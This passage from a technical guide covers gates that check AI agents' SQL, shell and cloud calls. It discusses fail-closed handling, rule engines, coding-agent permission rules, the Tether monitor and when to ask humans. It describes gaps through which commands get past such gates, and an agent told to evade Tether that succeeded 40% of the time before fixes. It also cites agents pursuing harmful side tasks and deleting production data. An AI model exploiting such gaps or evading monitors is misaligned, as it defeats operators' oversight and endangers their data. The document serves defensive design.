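The policy engine Cerbos has had the same problem. In July 2026, Cerbos (2026) documented that a condition with a runtime error counted as false, even in a rule that denies access. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, explains that this behavior is safe for a rule that grants access, but that in a deny rule "a broken expression quietly widens access". Cerbos announced in July that the next version would treat such a condition in a deny rule as true. In the August version, it instead added a strict mode, which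 denies the affected action after an error but is off by default. An administrator who read the July notice and then upgraded could easily assume that the protection was already on.

### Missing facts in Rego

Rego calls a missing value undefined. A comparison with an undefined value is also undefined, and a rule with an undefined condition doesn't match. The keyword `not` is different because it succeeds if the expression after it is either false or undefined. This makes the following permission faulty:

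```
allow contains "not destructive" if {
  not input.destructive
}
```

Suppose the gate sets `destructive` to true or false after reading the syntax tree. For E it sets nothing, so `not` succeeds and the rule permits E. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* opens with a rule of this form, `allow if { not input.user.external }`, which would admit a user whose record had no `external` field. The repair is to require an explicit false:

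```
allow contains "not destructive" if {
  input.destructive == false
}
```

A prohibition needs the opposite treatment, because it should match when the fact is missing:

| Condition | Destructive | Not destructive | Unknown | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `input.destructive` | Matches | No match | No match | Neither |
| `not input.destructive` | No match | Matches | Matches | Neither |
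| `input.destructive == false` | No match | Matches | No match | Permissions |
| `not input.destructive == false` | Matches | No match | Matches | Prohibitions |

A prohibition in Rego can also fail because of its error message, even when its main condition is met. If a rule builds the message with `sprintf` and one of the values is missing, the whole rule produces nothing. A rule that correctly identified a `DROP` would then fail to forbid it because the table's name was missing from the message. Open Policy Agent recommends string interpolation instead, which prints `<undefined>` in place of the missing value.

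Nested function calls cause a similar problem. Suppose a rule forbids changes to any table that isn't a scratch table, using the condition `not is_scratch(lower(input.table))`, where `lower` converts the name to lower case. By default, Rego evaluates `lower(input.table)` before it applies `not`. If the table is unknown, that evaluation fails and so does the rule, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Adding `import future.keywords.not` to the policy file makes Rego apply `not` to the entire expression, so the condition succeeds when the table is unknown and the prohibition applies.

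### What schema validation catches

A schema lists the facts a rule can use and their types. Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema before they are used. It finds misspelled names, comparisons between text and numbers, and conditions that read an optional fact without first checking that it is present. It would reject the faulty Cedar policy above if the schema marked `kind` as optional.

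Cedar's developers have formally proved that if requests match the schema, a policy validated in the default mode can raise errors only from integer overflow or missing entities. For example, a policy that reads a table's `protected` label will raise an error if the gate hasn't supplied an entry for that table.

The engine doesn't check by default that requests match the schema. If developers declare `kind` as required because every parsed statement has one, the faulty policy passes validation and then fails on E. They should therefore make a fact optional in the schema if the gate might be unable to establish it. The validator also accepts the version with `has` in the wrong place, because that version raises no error. Validation can show that a policy will run without errors, but not that it will make the right decision when a fact is missing.

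Open Policy Agent's checker also finds misspelled names. In an example from its documentation, a rule that forbids software images from untrusted sources looks up `kinds` instead of `kind`. The rule returns an empty list for an input with two forbidden images, as it would for an input with none. With a schema, the checker reports the unknown name immediately. However, it checks only the rules, not the input, so the gate still has to verify that each fact record is complete.

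### A rule for incomplete records

Let *f* be a complete fact record and *V*(*f*) the verdict that the rules give it. Let *K* be the facts that the gate has established. Several complete records may be consistent with *K*, one for each way of filling in the missing facts. The gate can then decide as follows:

- Allow if *V*(*f*) is allow for every *f* consistent with *K*.
- Deny if *V*(*f*) is deny for every *f* consistent with *K*.
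- Otherwise, hold or deny.

If the facts in *K* are correct, the statement's true record is among the records consistent with *K*. The gate therefore allows a statement only if it would also allow it with complete facts. Missing facts may cause unnecessary holds and refusals, but they can't make the gate allow something that its rules prohibit. This guarantee doesn't cover a parser that misreads a statement, because *K* then contains a false fact and excludes the true record.

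When E is to run in the production database, the gate can't determine whether it is a read, which the shop's rules allow, a deletion, which they hold, or a `DROP`, which they deny. Because these verdicts differ, the gate must not allow E. The text of E determines what it will do in PostgreSQL 17, but a gate that can't interpret the text can't use it to rule out any of these possibilities.

Now suppose the agent proposes E in a disposable test database that a script rebuilds every night, and the shop has added a rule that permits every statement there. The gate can allow E without parsing it, because the missing facts couldn't change the verdict. A gate that blocked everything it couldn't parse would block E here without protecting anything.

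This works only if the label describes everything the connection can reach. If the account can also write to a production database, or the test database can send commands to other systems, an unparsed statement could do damage elsewhere. The rule should also name the environments where it applies. Strands Agents recommends permitting named environments, such as "staging" and "dev", rather than forbidding "production", because a ban on "production" doesn't match a label that is missing or says "Production" or "prod".

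Some missing facts don't affect the verdict. The gate has no information on whether a backup covers `orders_backup`, but it can still deny D because the shop's rules deny every `DROP` in production. Similarly, it can hold C without counting rows, although the reviewer will want the number. A gate can save time by first gathering the facts that are quickest to get and stopping once every remaining possibility leads to the same verdict.

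#### Three-valued logic

A gate usually can't try every possible record, but it can approximate this by treating each condition as true, false or unknown. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, "*A* and *B*" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. "*A* or *B*" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. The negation of unknown is unknown. SQL uses the same logic for comparisons with `NULL`, its marker for a missing value.

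The gate then treats an unknown condition differently in permissions and prohibitions:

| Condition | In a permission | In a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| True | Permits the statement | Forbids the statement |
| False | Has no effect | Has no effect |
| Unknown | Has no effect | Forbids or holds the statement |

Cedar skips policies that produce errors, which matches this table for permissions but not for prohibitions. Rego departs from the table by treating the negation of an unknown condition as true. The library *auths-policy 0.0.1-rc.10*, documented on docs.rs, does keep a separate value for unknowns, and its evaluation can return "Indeterminate". Its strict function, meant for code that enforces the verdict, converts "Indeterminate" to a denial but leaves a request for approval unchanged.

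Three-valued logic can be stricter than necessary. Suppose one rule permits reads and another permits everything except reads. If the kind of action is unknown, both conditions are unknown and the gate refuses, even though one of the rules must apply. The rule author can fix this by replacing both with a single permission that doesn't test the kind of action.

### Responses to an unparsed statement

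The rule for incomplete records establishes that E can't simply run in production, but the gate still has several ways to respond.

| Response | Result for E | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny it | E doesn't run | Legitimate work stops, and the agent may look for another route to the data |
| Return the parser's error | The agent rewrites E as a plain deletion, which the gate can parse and hold | Each attempt takes another call to the model, and the rewrite may do something different |
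| Try the database's own parser | PostgreSQL 17's parser reads E, and the gate holds it as a deletion | The team has a second parser to maintain, or the gate sends unread text to the database |
| Search the raw text | The gate finds `DELETE` and flags the statement | The search raises false alarms, and finding nothing proves nothing |
| Ask a person | A reviewer reads the text and decides | The reviewer has to spend time on it, with no row estimate |

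Returning the error is often the best response to an agent that isn't hostile, because there are usually several ways to write a deletion. The agent could replace E with this:

```
DELETE FROM orders o
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM orders_to_keep k WHERE k.id = o.id
);
```

This statement deletes the same rows as E, and the gate can parse it, estimate the rows and hold it for approval. But the agent could write the condition as `id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM orders_to_keep)`. If any `id` in `orders_to_keep` is `NULL`, that condition is never true, so the statement deletes nothing. The gate should check each rewrite as a new statement instead of treating it as equivalent to the original.

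The gate should also limit the number of attempts. An agent that keeps revising a statement until the gate accepts it may unintentionally arrive at one that the parser misreads. For example, after two failed attempts, the gate could hold the statement and show the reviewer all the versions.

If the database's parser isn't available as a separate package, the gate can run `EXPLAIN` on E and read the target table and row estimate from the plan. The gate is then sending the production database text that it couldn't parse, so it should use a read-only transaction and an interface that accepts only one statement at a time. PostgreSQL can't produce a plan for a schema change, so this method doesn't help with an unparsed `DROP` or `ALTER`.

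Searching the raw text of an unparsed statement is useful as long as the result can only make the verdict stricter. A gate that holds unparsed statements by default can change the hold to a denial if it finds `DROP` in the text. It must keep the hold even if it finds no dangerous words, because a statement without them can still call a function that deletes data. AEGIS applies a similar principle when it flags a call that its scanner could read only in part.

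For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, recommends pausing ambiguous or high-risk actions for human approval. A reviewer who knows SQL can tell from the text of E that it deletes orders, but not how many, because that depends on the contents of `orders_to_keep`. The approval request should list the row count as "unknown" because a reviewer could take a blank or a zero to mean no rows are at risk.

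### When the gate itself fails

A gate can also fail on a statement it can parse. The policy engine might crash, the network connection to it might go down, or nobody might answer an approval request.

GitLab fails closed in this situation by withholding all tools from the agent, and OpenAI's guidance for cybersecurity work is to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. According to AWS, an Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway that lacks permission to query its policy engine denies every tool call, even those the policies would permit. Fuze's small agent toolkit goes further and stops the agent altogether if the engine crashes, returns malformed output or takes too long, according to its documentation, *Cerbos policies*. Stopping the agent keeps it from looking for a way around the gate after repeated refusals, but it also interrupts work that could have continued safely.

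Other designs let the administrator choose to continue. The Strands Agents gate runs the developer's code to look up the user and other context. If that code finds no user, the gate denies the call. If the code crashes, the error goes to the calling program by default, but the developer can set the gate to deny the call or proceed with it instead. With "proceed", a crash can therefore let through a call that the gate would have denied if the lookup had worked and found no user. Govcraft's *Middleware & Auth*, which documents a web service framework that uses Cedar, describes a single `fail_open` setting for errors and shows it switched off.

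The argument for letting agents continue during a policy service outage is that blocking them would stop every agent at once, including one that is helping to restore a broken system. Frequent stoppages also tempt people to give an agent a direct connection to the database, which may remain long after the outage.

The argument for blocking a call is that a wrongful deletion usually costs far more than a delay. Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked call causes a serious loss *L*, and let *c* be the cost of blocking a call. Allowing the call is cheaper only if *pL* < *c*. If a blocked call costs $2 and a wrongful deletion costs $200,000, *p* has to be below 1 in 100,000. Nobody has measured *p* for agents in general, and it may be higher when the gate is failing, since a long or unusual statement may have caused the crash.

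For reads, though, *p* is close to zero, so the agent can often keep reading during an outage while its writes wait. The software around the agent can switch it to a read-only account until the gate is working again. If the shop permits all reads, this is consistent with the rule for incomplete records, because the main fact the gate is missing, the kind of statement, no longer affects the verdict. The account should have access only to data the agent may see, since the gate's rules on confidential tables aren't working either.

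Where the gate runs also affects what happens when it crashes. If the gate is a function inside the agent's own program, the surrounding code might catch the error and run the tool anyway. If it is a separate program that holds the only copy of the database password, a crash cuts the agent off from the database. The second arrangement is safer because it doesn't depend on correct error handling.

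A policy service that wrongly returns an empty list of rules is harder to detect than one that reports an error. In GitLab, where a tool with no rule may default to "Always Allow", an empty list could allow a call that a service error would block. In AgentCore, a policy engine with no policies denies everything, according to AWS. Strands Agents reduces the risk during updates by checking new rule files before it uses them and keeping the old rules if the check fails.

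If an approval request times out, the gate should refuse the call or leave it pending rather than treat silence as consent. OpenAI's toolkit can save a paused run and resume it when someone responds, so an agent that asks for approval on Friday evening doesn't have to start again on Monday. The number of matching rows may have changed by then, so the gate should gather the facts again before it runs the statement, and ask for a new approval if they differ much.

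### Testing the gate with missing facts

To test whether a gate fails closed, a team can replace the database with a stand-in that records every statement it receives. The gate's own log isn't enough, because a statement that gets past a broken gate may never appear in it.

The team sends the gate statements its parser can't handle, and confirms that none sent over a production connection reaches the stand-in. E is a good test for a parser that predates PostgreSQL 17. The inputs that *sqlpolicy* refuses are good tests too. According to pkg.go.dev, they include overlong text, unterminated text, null characters and bytes that aren't valid text. Statements nested beyond the parser's depth limit are also worth testing.

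To test how the gate handles missing facts, the team takes recorded statements with complete fact records, deletes facts from each record and runs the rules again. No deletion should turn a hold or a denial into an allow. The shop's record has eight facts, so each statement has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of known and missing facts. A thousand statements would need 256,000 evaluations, which would take a little over four minutes at one millisecond each. The team should also try replacing facts with empty lists and zeros, since faulty software often reports unknown values that way.

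The test records also have to exercise each part of a condition. In an example from One Cloud Please, a login rule accepts either a connection from the primary site or an emergency account, but the name of the emergency field is misspelled. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second part if the first is true, so the rule works for connections from the primary site but fails when someone needs to use the emergency account from elsewhere. A test with a connection from another site would reveal the mistake.

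The team tests how the gate handles a missing decision by shutting down the policy engine, delaying its answer past the deadline, making it return malformed output, removing the gate's permission to query it and letting an approval request expire. In each case, the stand-in should receive no writes. The team should then restart the policy engine and check that the gate rechecks any statements held during the outage before releasing them.

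A gate that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so the suite also needs statements that the gate must allow, such as A and B. The team should repeat the tests after every upgrade, since a new version can change how the engine treats errors. Cerbos lets administrators run their existing tests in strict mode before turning it on, so they can see which rules would start denying requests. Since July 2026, its logs have also recorded every condition that raises an error, which gives administrators a list of rules to repair.

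## Do the same methods work for shell commands and cloud APIs?

Many agents can also use a shell, the program that reads a typed command and starts other programs to carry it out. A gate in front of a shell does the same job as a gate in front of a database, but it has much less information about what a command will do before the command runs.

Suppose the shop's agent archives some files of old orders that someone exported from the database:

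`cd $EXPORT_DIR && gzip orders-2023-*.csv && python3 report.py > summary.txt`

The command moves to the export folder, compresses the 2023 files, runs a script and saves the script's output in `summary.txt`. The symbol `&&` means each part runs only if the part before it succeeded.

| Part | What the text shows | What the gate can't tell from the text |
|---|---|---|
| `cd $EXPORT_DIR` | The shell changes folder | Which folder it changes to |
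| `gzip orders-2023-*.csv` | `gzip` receives the files whose names fit the pattern | How many files fit, and what they contain |
| `python3 report.py` | Python runs a script | What the script does |
| `> summary.txt` | The output goes to a file | Where the file is, and whether it replaces an older one |

Some of these facts are missing because the shell replaces `$EXPORT_DIR` and `*` with actual values just before it starts each program, a step called expansion. If `EXPORT_DIR` is unset, the first part becomes a bare `cd`, which moves to the user's home folder, where the rest of the command runs. A gate can expand the command itself, but its settings may differ from the shell's, and the files may change before the command runs.

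Wildcard expansion can also change what a program does, because the program may treat a file name that begins with a hyphen as an option. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode therefore asks for approval before running programs such as `find` or `sort` with an unquoted wildcard.

A program's name is a poor guide to its effect. `gzip` normally deletes each original file after writing the compressed copy, although nothing in the command mentions deletion. `find` searches for files but has an option to delete the ones it finds. The effect of `python3` depends on the script it runs. The gate could read `report.py`, but a script can load other scripts or assemble a command while it runs, much like the stored procedures discussed earlier.

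A command can also contain another command inside a loop or a substitution, which inserts the output of one command into the text of another. Some programs, such as `timeout`, run other programs, so a gate that reads only the first word will check the wrong program.

For SQL, the gate could fill many such gaps from the catalogue and the planner. A shell has no general equivalent of `EXPLAIN`, so a preview is available only if a program's developers built one. For example, `terraform plan` lists the cloud resources that Terraform would create or destroy.

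### How four coding agents check commands

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) all let users write rules for shell commands. They differ most in how they treat commands that are hard to parse.

| | Where it splits a command | Which rule wins | A command it can't parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Between commands made only of plain words | Forbidden, then prompt, then allow | The rules apply to the whole script as one command |
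| Claude Code | At every common separator, including line breaks | Deny, then ask, then allow | It asks for approval |
| Gemini CLI | At "and", "or" and semicolons | The rule with the highest priority | Not documented |
| VS Code | Wherever its bash or PowerShell grammar finds a subcommand | "Require approval" beats "run automatically" | Not documented |

**Codex.** The rules decide which commands may run outside Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, explains that Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. The archive command contains a variable, a wildcard and a redirection (the `>` that sends output to a file), and any one of these prevents splitting. Codex then checks its rules against a single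 bash call with the whole script as an argument.

OpenAI calls this handling conservative, which is true for permissions, since a rule that allows `gzip` no longer matches and can't approve the script. But a rule that forbids `gzip` no longer matches either, which is the same problem as a prohibition that ignores a missing fact. The safety of the unsplit script then depends on the sandbox and on whether Codex asks before leaving it. An administrator could add a rule that prompts for any call to `bash -lc`. By the documented logic, this rule should match the scripts that Codex doesn't split and not affect the ones it does.

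Rule authors can also list examples of commands that a Codex rule should and shouldn't match. Codex checks the examples when it loads the rules, so a mistake in a pattern shows up before the rule takes effect.

**Claude Code.** Anthropic makes deny rules match more broadly than allow rules. A compound command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but a deny rule applies if any part matches, even inside a loop or a substitution. Deny rules ignore any variable set at the start of a command, while allow rules ignore only variables that Anthropic considers safe. If a path is a symbolic link (a file that points to another), an allow rule must match both the link and its target, while a deny rule needs to match only one.

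If Claude Code can parse only part of a command, it asks the user instead of treating the rest as harmless. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, its parsing limit. In manual mode it would also ask about the archive command, since `gzip` isn't on its list of read-only programs. It also can't determine where `summary.txt` will be after a `cd` to an unknown folder.

A deny rule normally can't have exceptions. But if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the user hasn't signed in with a team or enterprise account, an installed extension, which Anthropic calls a mod, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. A company that relies on deny rules should therefore use managed settings.

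**Gemini CLI.** According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI splits a command at `&&`, `||` and `;` and blocks the whole command if any part is disallowed. It would also ask the user to approve the archive command, which contains a redirection, unless the matching rule explicitly permits redirection. If the session has no user to ask, Gemini CLI denies any command that needs approval.

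When several rules match, Gemini CLI applies the one with the highest priority, not the strictest one. According to Gemini CLI's policy engine documentation, the number combines the rule's source with a value that its author chose:

final priority = tier + (author's value ÷ 1000)

Administrators' rules are in the highest tier, so a user can't override them. Within a tier, a user can forbid `rm` (the command that deletes files) with a rule of value 100 and still permit one particular deletion with a rule of value 200. This is more convenient than strictest-wins, which would require editing the prohibition, but a carelessly written permission with a high value can override a prohibition that someone else depends on.

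Some rules can also be inactive without anyone having disabled them. Gemini CLI ignores the administrators' policy folder if its ownership or file permissions are wrong. This stops an intruder from planting rules there, but it also disables the administrators' own prohibitions. In the version documented in August 2026, rules stored in a project's folder had no effect. A team should test that a prohibited command fails instead of assuming that a rule file is active.

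VS Code's rules can only require approval for a command or waive it. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a rule set to `false` requires approval but does not block the command. In sessions that use the Copilot agent, VS Code may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it checks the rules, so a matching `false` rule doesn't always produce a prompt.

VS Code parses zsh and fish commands with the grammar for bash, which is like parsing SQL with the wrong dialect. Its grammars may also miss a subcommand, which is worse than a parse error because the rules can then approve a command after checking only part of it. Microsoft describes automatic approval as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Anthropic makes the same point about its deny rules, which match the usual way of starting a program but not every way.

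A recurring flaw is that a rule covers one way of reaching a file but not another. Vendors fix these gaps one at a time. In some older versions of Claude Code, for example, a deny rule written for a linked folder did not protect the same folder under its real path. Version 2.1.268 fixed this, and version 2.1.269 began checking the files that the program `tee` writes. An outdated agent may therefore still have gaps that its vendor has already fixed and publicly described.

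### Running the command on a copy

A gate can avoid predicting a command's effects by running it somewhere harmless first. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a monitor that works this way:

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open, write or delete files. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
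3. Tether translates the recording into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
4. It compares the actions with a policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer. It decides on each network request while the command is still running, since a program may need the reply to continue.

By the time Tether judges the archive command, the shell has filled in the folder and the file names, and `report.py` has run. A simplified rule on deletions in Tether's language looks like this:

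```
rule protect_files : on delete(target)
if ¬(target ∈ ProtectedPaths)
then allow else deny "protected path delete"
```

The rule applies to `gzip` as well as to `rm`, because both use a system call to remove a file. If the exports were protected, the rule would stop the archive command even though the compressed copies preserve the data. The system call that removes a file contains no information about whether anyone needed it.

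Tether also tracks where data goes. Each file has a label, such as public or sensitive, and a copy receives the stricter of two labels:

label of copy = max(label of source, label of destination folder)

The paper's example is an agent that may upload a status report but not an inventory of servers. If the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report becomes sensitive and Tether blocks the next upload, even though it allowed the same command earlier. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether conservatively treats the second as derived from the first.

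#### What a typed tool makes visible

Sistla and colleagues write the same restriction in Dogwood, a language from Amazon that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. They try it for two kinds of agent. One has typed file tools, so it copies a file by making a call with a `source` and a `destination`. The rule can forbid uploading a file if an earlier call copied the inventory into it and nothing has overwritten the file since. The rule compares the arguments of the two calls, so it works for any destination.

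The other agent has only a general shell tool, so the record of each earlier call is one string. Dogwood can compare that string with an exact text or a wildcard, but it can't extract the destination from it. The rule therefore has to quote the copy command word for word, and it matches only that wording. The rule's author wants to express the same condition in both cases, but only the typed call contains the facts needed to do so.

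Even with typed tools, a rule can miss copied data. By default, the Dogwood rule looks back at most 24 hours, and it covers a direct copy but not a copy of a copy. With *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, or 39 for three kinds and three copies. Tether needs only one rule because copied data keeps its label. Tether's developers chose this example, which suits their design, but their point about strings also applies to a rule on deletions.

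#### What was proved and what was tested

The team wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding a permission can't override a matching prohibition and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy in their experiments, including that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, changes a protected system file outside the listed exceptions.

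The proofs assume that Tether derives the right abstract actions from the system calls. The team tested that assumption by generating random chains of file operations and comparing Tether's verdicts with the correct ones. They also instructed an agent to get around the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it exposed, such as a failure to track hard links (additional names for the same file).

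For the main test, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some sessions, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its ordinary work. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions whose actions it could model and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't mention, and in seven it had contacted an undeclared host. A gate with a hold verdict could have held these 57 for human approval. The other 17 involved commands that incidentally opened secret files, such as a search through every file.

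The same rules would probably fall short of the perfect score on new tasks, because the team repeatedly revised the policy using its results on benchmark sessions. The count also leaves out everything Tether can't model. The team judged that 28.2% of sessions from one benchmark and 22.1% from the other required understanding content, for example to recognize a malicious edit to code that the agent was allowed to change. In a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, Tether could detect a background process or a database connection, but not what happened inside it.

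For the shop, Tether's most serious limitation is how it handles databases. It can block a connection to PostgreSQL but can't distinguish statement B from statement C, so it could only complement a gate that reads SQL. The prototype's tracer also slows commands down. Harmful sessions are rare in practice, so most alarms would be false. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, a 4.7% error rate would stop about 46 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

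### Deletions at the cloud provider

The PocketOS deletion would not have passed through a gate on `run_sql`, because it was a request to the cloud provider's API. An API request is much easier to parse than a shell command because it names an operation and a resource, and no shell expands it. But the request doesn't show that volume `vol-83` holds the production database and its backups. That information has to come from the provider's inventory, just as information about cascading deletions has to come from the database catalogue.

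The harder problem is where to put the gate. The PocketOS agent called the API directly. A gate on the company's side would catch such a call only if all of the agent's network traffic passed through it and it could read the operation, which encryption normally hides. Tether so far decrypts encrypted web traffic only for the services that its developers simulated. The provider receives every request in readable form, whether it came from a script, a dashboard or Terraform, so it can check every call that affects its own resources.

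A scoped token limits what its holder can do. If the PocketOS token had been limited to web domains, the deletion would have failed. Techzine notes that nothing separated the test environment from production for this action. A token valid only for the test environment would also have prevented the deletion, provided the production volume was registered elsewhere. But somebody has to create a scoped token for each task and replace it when the task changes, so people under time pressure issue broad tokens that always work.

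Deletion protection is a setting on the resource itself. Amazon's managed database service, for example, won't delete a database while the setting is on, so the DataTalks.Club agent would have gotten an error for the database when it ran `terraform destroy`. The agent's token must not have permission to change the setting, because the agent could then turn it off and delete the database. Deletion protection also doesn't restrict SQL, so an agent could still delete every row in a protected database.

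With delayed deletion, the provider takes the resource out of service but keeps the data for a fixed period, during which the customer can cancel. Railway's 48-hour delay applied to deletions made through its dashboard but not through its API. Nobody has to predict which deletions are mistakes, but someone has to notice a mistake before the period ends. The loss of a live reservation system is obvious within minutes, whereas an archive deleted on a Friday evening could be gone for good by Monday. Customers also pay for storage they no longer want, and data that the law requires them to erase is kept longer. An agent's token should not be able to shorten the delay, and the backups need to be stored outside the resource being deleted.

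### Reading, replacing or confining commands

A team that gives an agent a shell can read its commands, replace them with typed tools or confine them in a sandbox. Each choice makes the agent less useful in a different way.

A gate that reads shell commands lets the agent use any program, but it interrupts the work whenever it can't parse a command. This will happen often, because shell commands commonly use variables, wildcards and redirections. Rules about a program's arguments are particularly fragile. To limit an agent to certain websites, Anthropic suggests denying shell programs that access the network and offering its typed `WebFetch` tool with a list of permitted domains. The typed tool isn't enough by itself, because an agent with an unrestricted shell can still reach any site.

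In the shop, a tool called `archive_exports(year)` could replace the archive command. The gate would then check a number instead of a script, and the developer could make the tool keep the originals until it has checked the compressed copies. This works well for an operations agent with a dozen recurring jobs but badly for a programming agent, which has to run compilers, tests and code it has just written. A restricted shell allows more than dedicated tools but less than a full shell. Amazon's Strands Box records which files its built-in commands read and write, but Sistla and colleagues couldn't run it on their two benchmarks because its shell doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs or general Python scripts.

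A sandbox limits the effects of a command without interpreting it. According to OpenAI, the limits in Codex apply to any program that a command starts, so they hold whatever `report.py` contains. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox, while the agent checks its permission rules inside its own process, according to University of Vermont guidance. That sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which still needs rules.

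A sandbox blocks work that crosses its boundary, such as downloading a package or updating a production server. Codex then prompts the user for approval, so a tight sandbox brings back some of the interruptions it was meant to remove. Inside the boundary, the sandbox doesn't distinguish useful deletions from harmful ones. An agent that can write to the export folder can also empty it, so the folder needs a copy elsewhere.

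The shop could combine the three methods by giving its agent a sandboxed shell, with a copy of the exports but no network access or production credentials, and typed tools for changing orders and cloud resources. The gate would check the arguments of those tools closely. It would need to check shell commands only when the agent asked to run one outside the sandbox.

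## When should a person be asked?

A hold takes up someone's working time and leaves the agent waiting. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined ask people to approve actions during a task. A single coding task can trigger dozens of these prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who see too many start to approve by reflex. Each unnecessary hold therefore makes the necessary ones less useful.

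### Grounds for asking

Five properties of a call can justify a hold, but each also applies to calls that nobody needs to review.

| Ground | Asking is right | Asking wastes attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the loss | Deleting customers' uploaded contracts when no other copy exists | Dropping a scratch table that a script can rebuild |
| The call changes many rows | Statement C, which deletes 180,000 orders | Deleting 180,000 expired login sessions, as the shop does every night |
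| The data is in production | Changing the price of every product on sale | Statement B, which cancels one order and is easy to reverse |
| The user didn't request the action | Deleting customer accounts during a task about old orders | Reading the customer table to find out which orders are tests |
| The gate is missing facts | Statement E in production, when the gate can't parse it | Statement E in a disposable test database, where the rules permit everything |

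Several of these grounds matter mainly in combination. *The Command Was Allowed. It Wasn't Safe*, a blog post by hoop.dev, which sells database gateways, gives the example of a statement that deletes all inactive records. The statement is harmless on a staging table of 500 rows but could cause an outage on a production table of 50 million.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, or if the action is irreversible or would exceed a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the agent would ask before permanently deleting a single expired session. *Magentic-UI* (2025) instead gives a language model written criteria and examples to decide when to ask. Submitting a web form needs approval, but clicking a button that only moves the focus on a page does not. The model must also request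 approval whenever it is unsure.

To detect an action the user didn't request, a gate needs something to compare it with. When a task starts, the software could record which tables the task should change, and the gate could then hold changes to any others. If a task should change only the orders table, this would catch the deletion of customer accounts but not the deletion of the wrong orders.

When a fact is missing, the gate should look for it before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks information and can either search for it or ask. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. If the gate needs a row count, it should usually run another query, because a reviewer would have to run the same one. But perhaps only a person knows what a table called `orders_backup` is for.

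Two database products let administrators write such grounds as rules. Alibaba Cloud's *SQL changes*, last updated in March 2026, documents the rules in its Data Management Service (DMS). These rules can test the environment, the kind of statement, the number of rows, the tables and whether the statement involves sensitive columns. Each matching rule assigns a risk level, and the highest level determines who must approve the change. By default, changes in offline environments need no approval. A change that matches no risk rule goes to the database administrator.

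Bytebase's *Tutorial* describes a similar list of conditions, but the first matching rule decides which approvals a change needs. Bytebase also calculates a risk level from the kind of statement. Deleting one order gets the same level as C, so an administrator has to add a condition on affected rows to distinguish them.

### Weighing the cost of asking

A mistake does more harm if the change is irreversible, large or made to production data. An action is more likely to be a mistake when the user didn't request it or the gate can't parse it. Whoever writes the rule for asking a person has to weigh both the harm and the likelihood of a mistake against the reviewer's time.

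Comparing expected costs and benefits in this way is an old idea in interface design. In his lecture slides, Mutlu traces it to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes its use in LookOut, an assistant that decided when to help schedule meetings.

Let:

- *p* be the chance that the action is wrong
- *L* be the loss if a wrong action runs
- *q* be the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action
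- *c* be the cost of the review
- *V* be the value of a correct action.

Assume that the reviewer passes every correct action and that an action that doesn't run is worth nothing. The average value of each verdict is then:

| Verdict | Average value |
|---|---|
| Allow | (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* |
| Ask | (1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* − *c* |
| Deny | 0 |

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *pqL* − *c*, so asking beats allowing when:

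*pqL* > *c*

Asking beats denying when the second line is above zero:

(1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of the agent's proposed deletions are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and a review costs $5. With *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.6 and *c* = 5, the three verdicts compare as follows:

| Loss and value | Allow | Ask | Deny | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = $20, *V* = $10 | 9.80 − 0.40 = $9.40 | 9.80 − 0.16 − 5 = $4.64 | $0 | Allow |
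| *L* = $50,000, *V* = $10 | 9.80 − 1,000 = −$990.20 | 9.80 − 400 − 5 = −$395.20 | $0 | Deny |
| *L* = $50,000, *V* = $2,000 | 1,960 − 1,000 = $960 | 1,960 − 400 − 5 = $1,555 | $0 | Ask |

In the first case, a review prevents an average loss of only 0.02 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.24, less than the $5 the review costs. In the other two, it prevents an average loss of $600. The middle case could be a deletion that only makes a table tidier. Even with a review, the errors the reviewer misses cost $400 on average, far more than a tidier table is worth. The last case could be a deletion that frees disk space the shop needs to keep taking orders.

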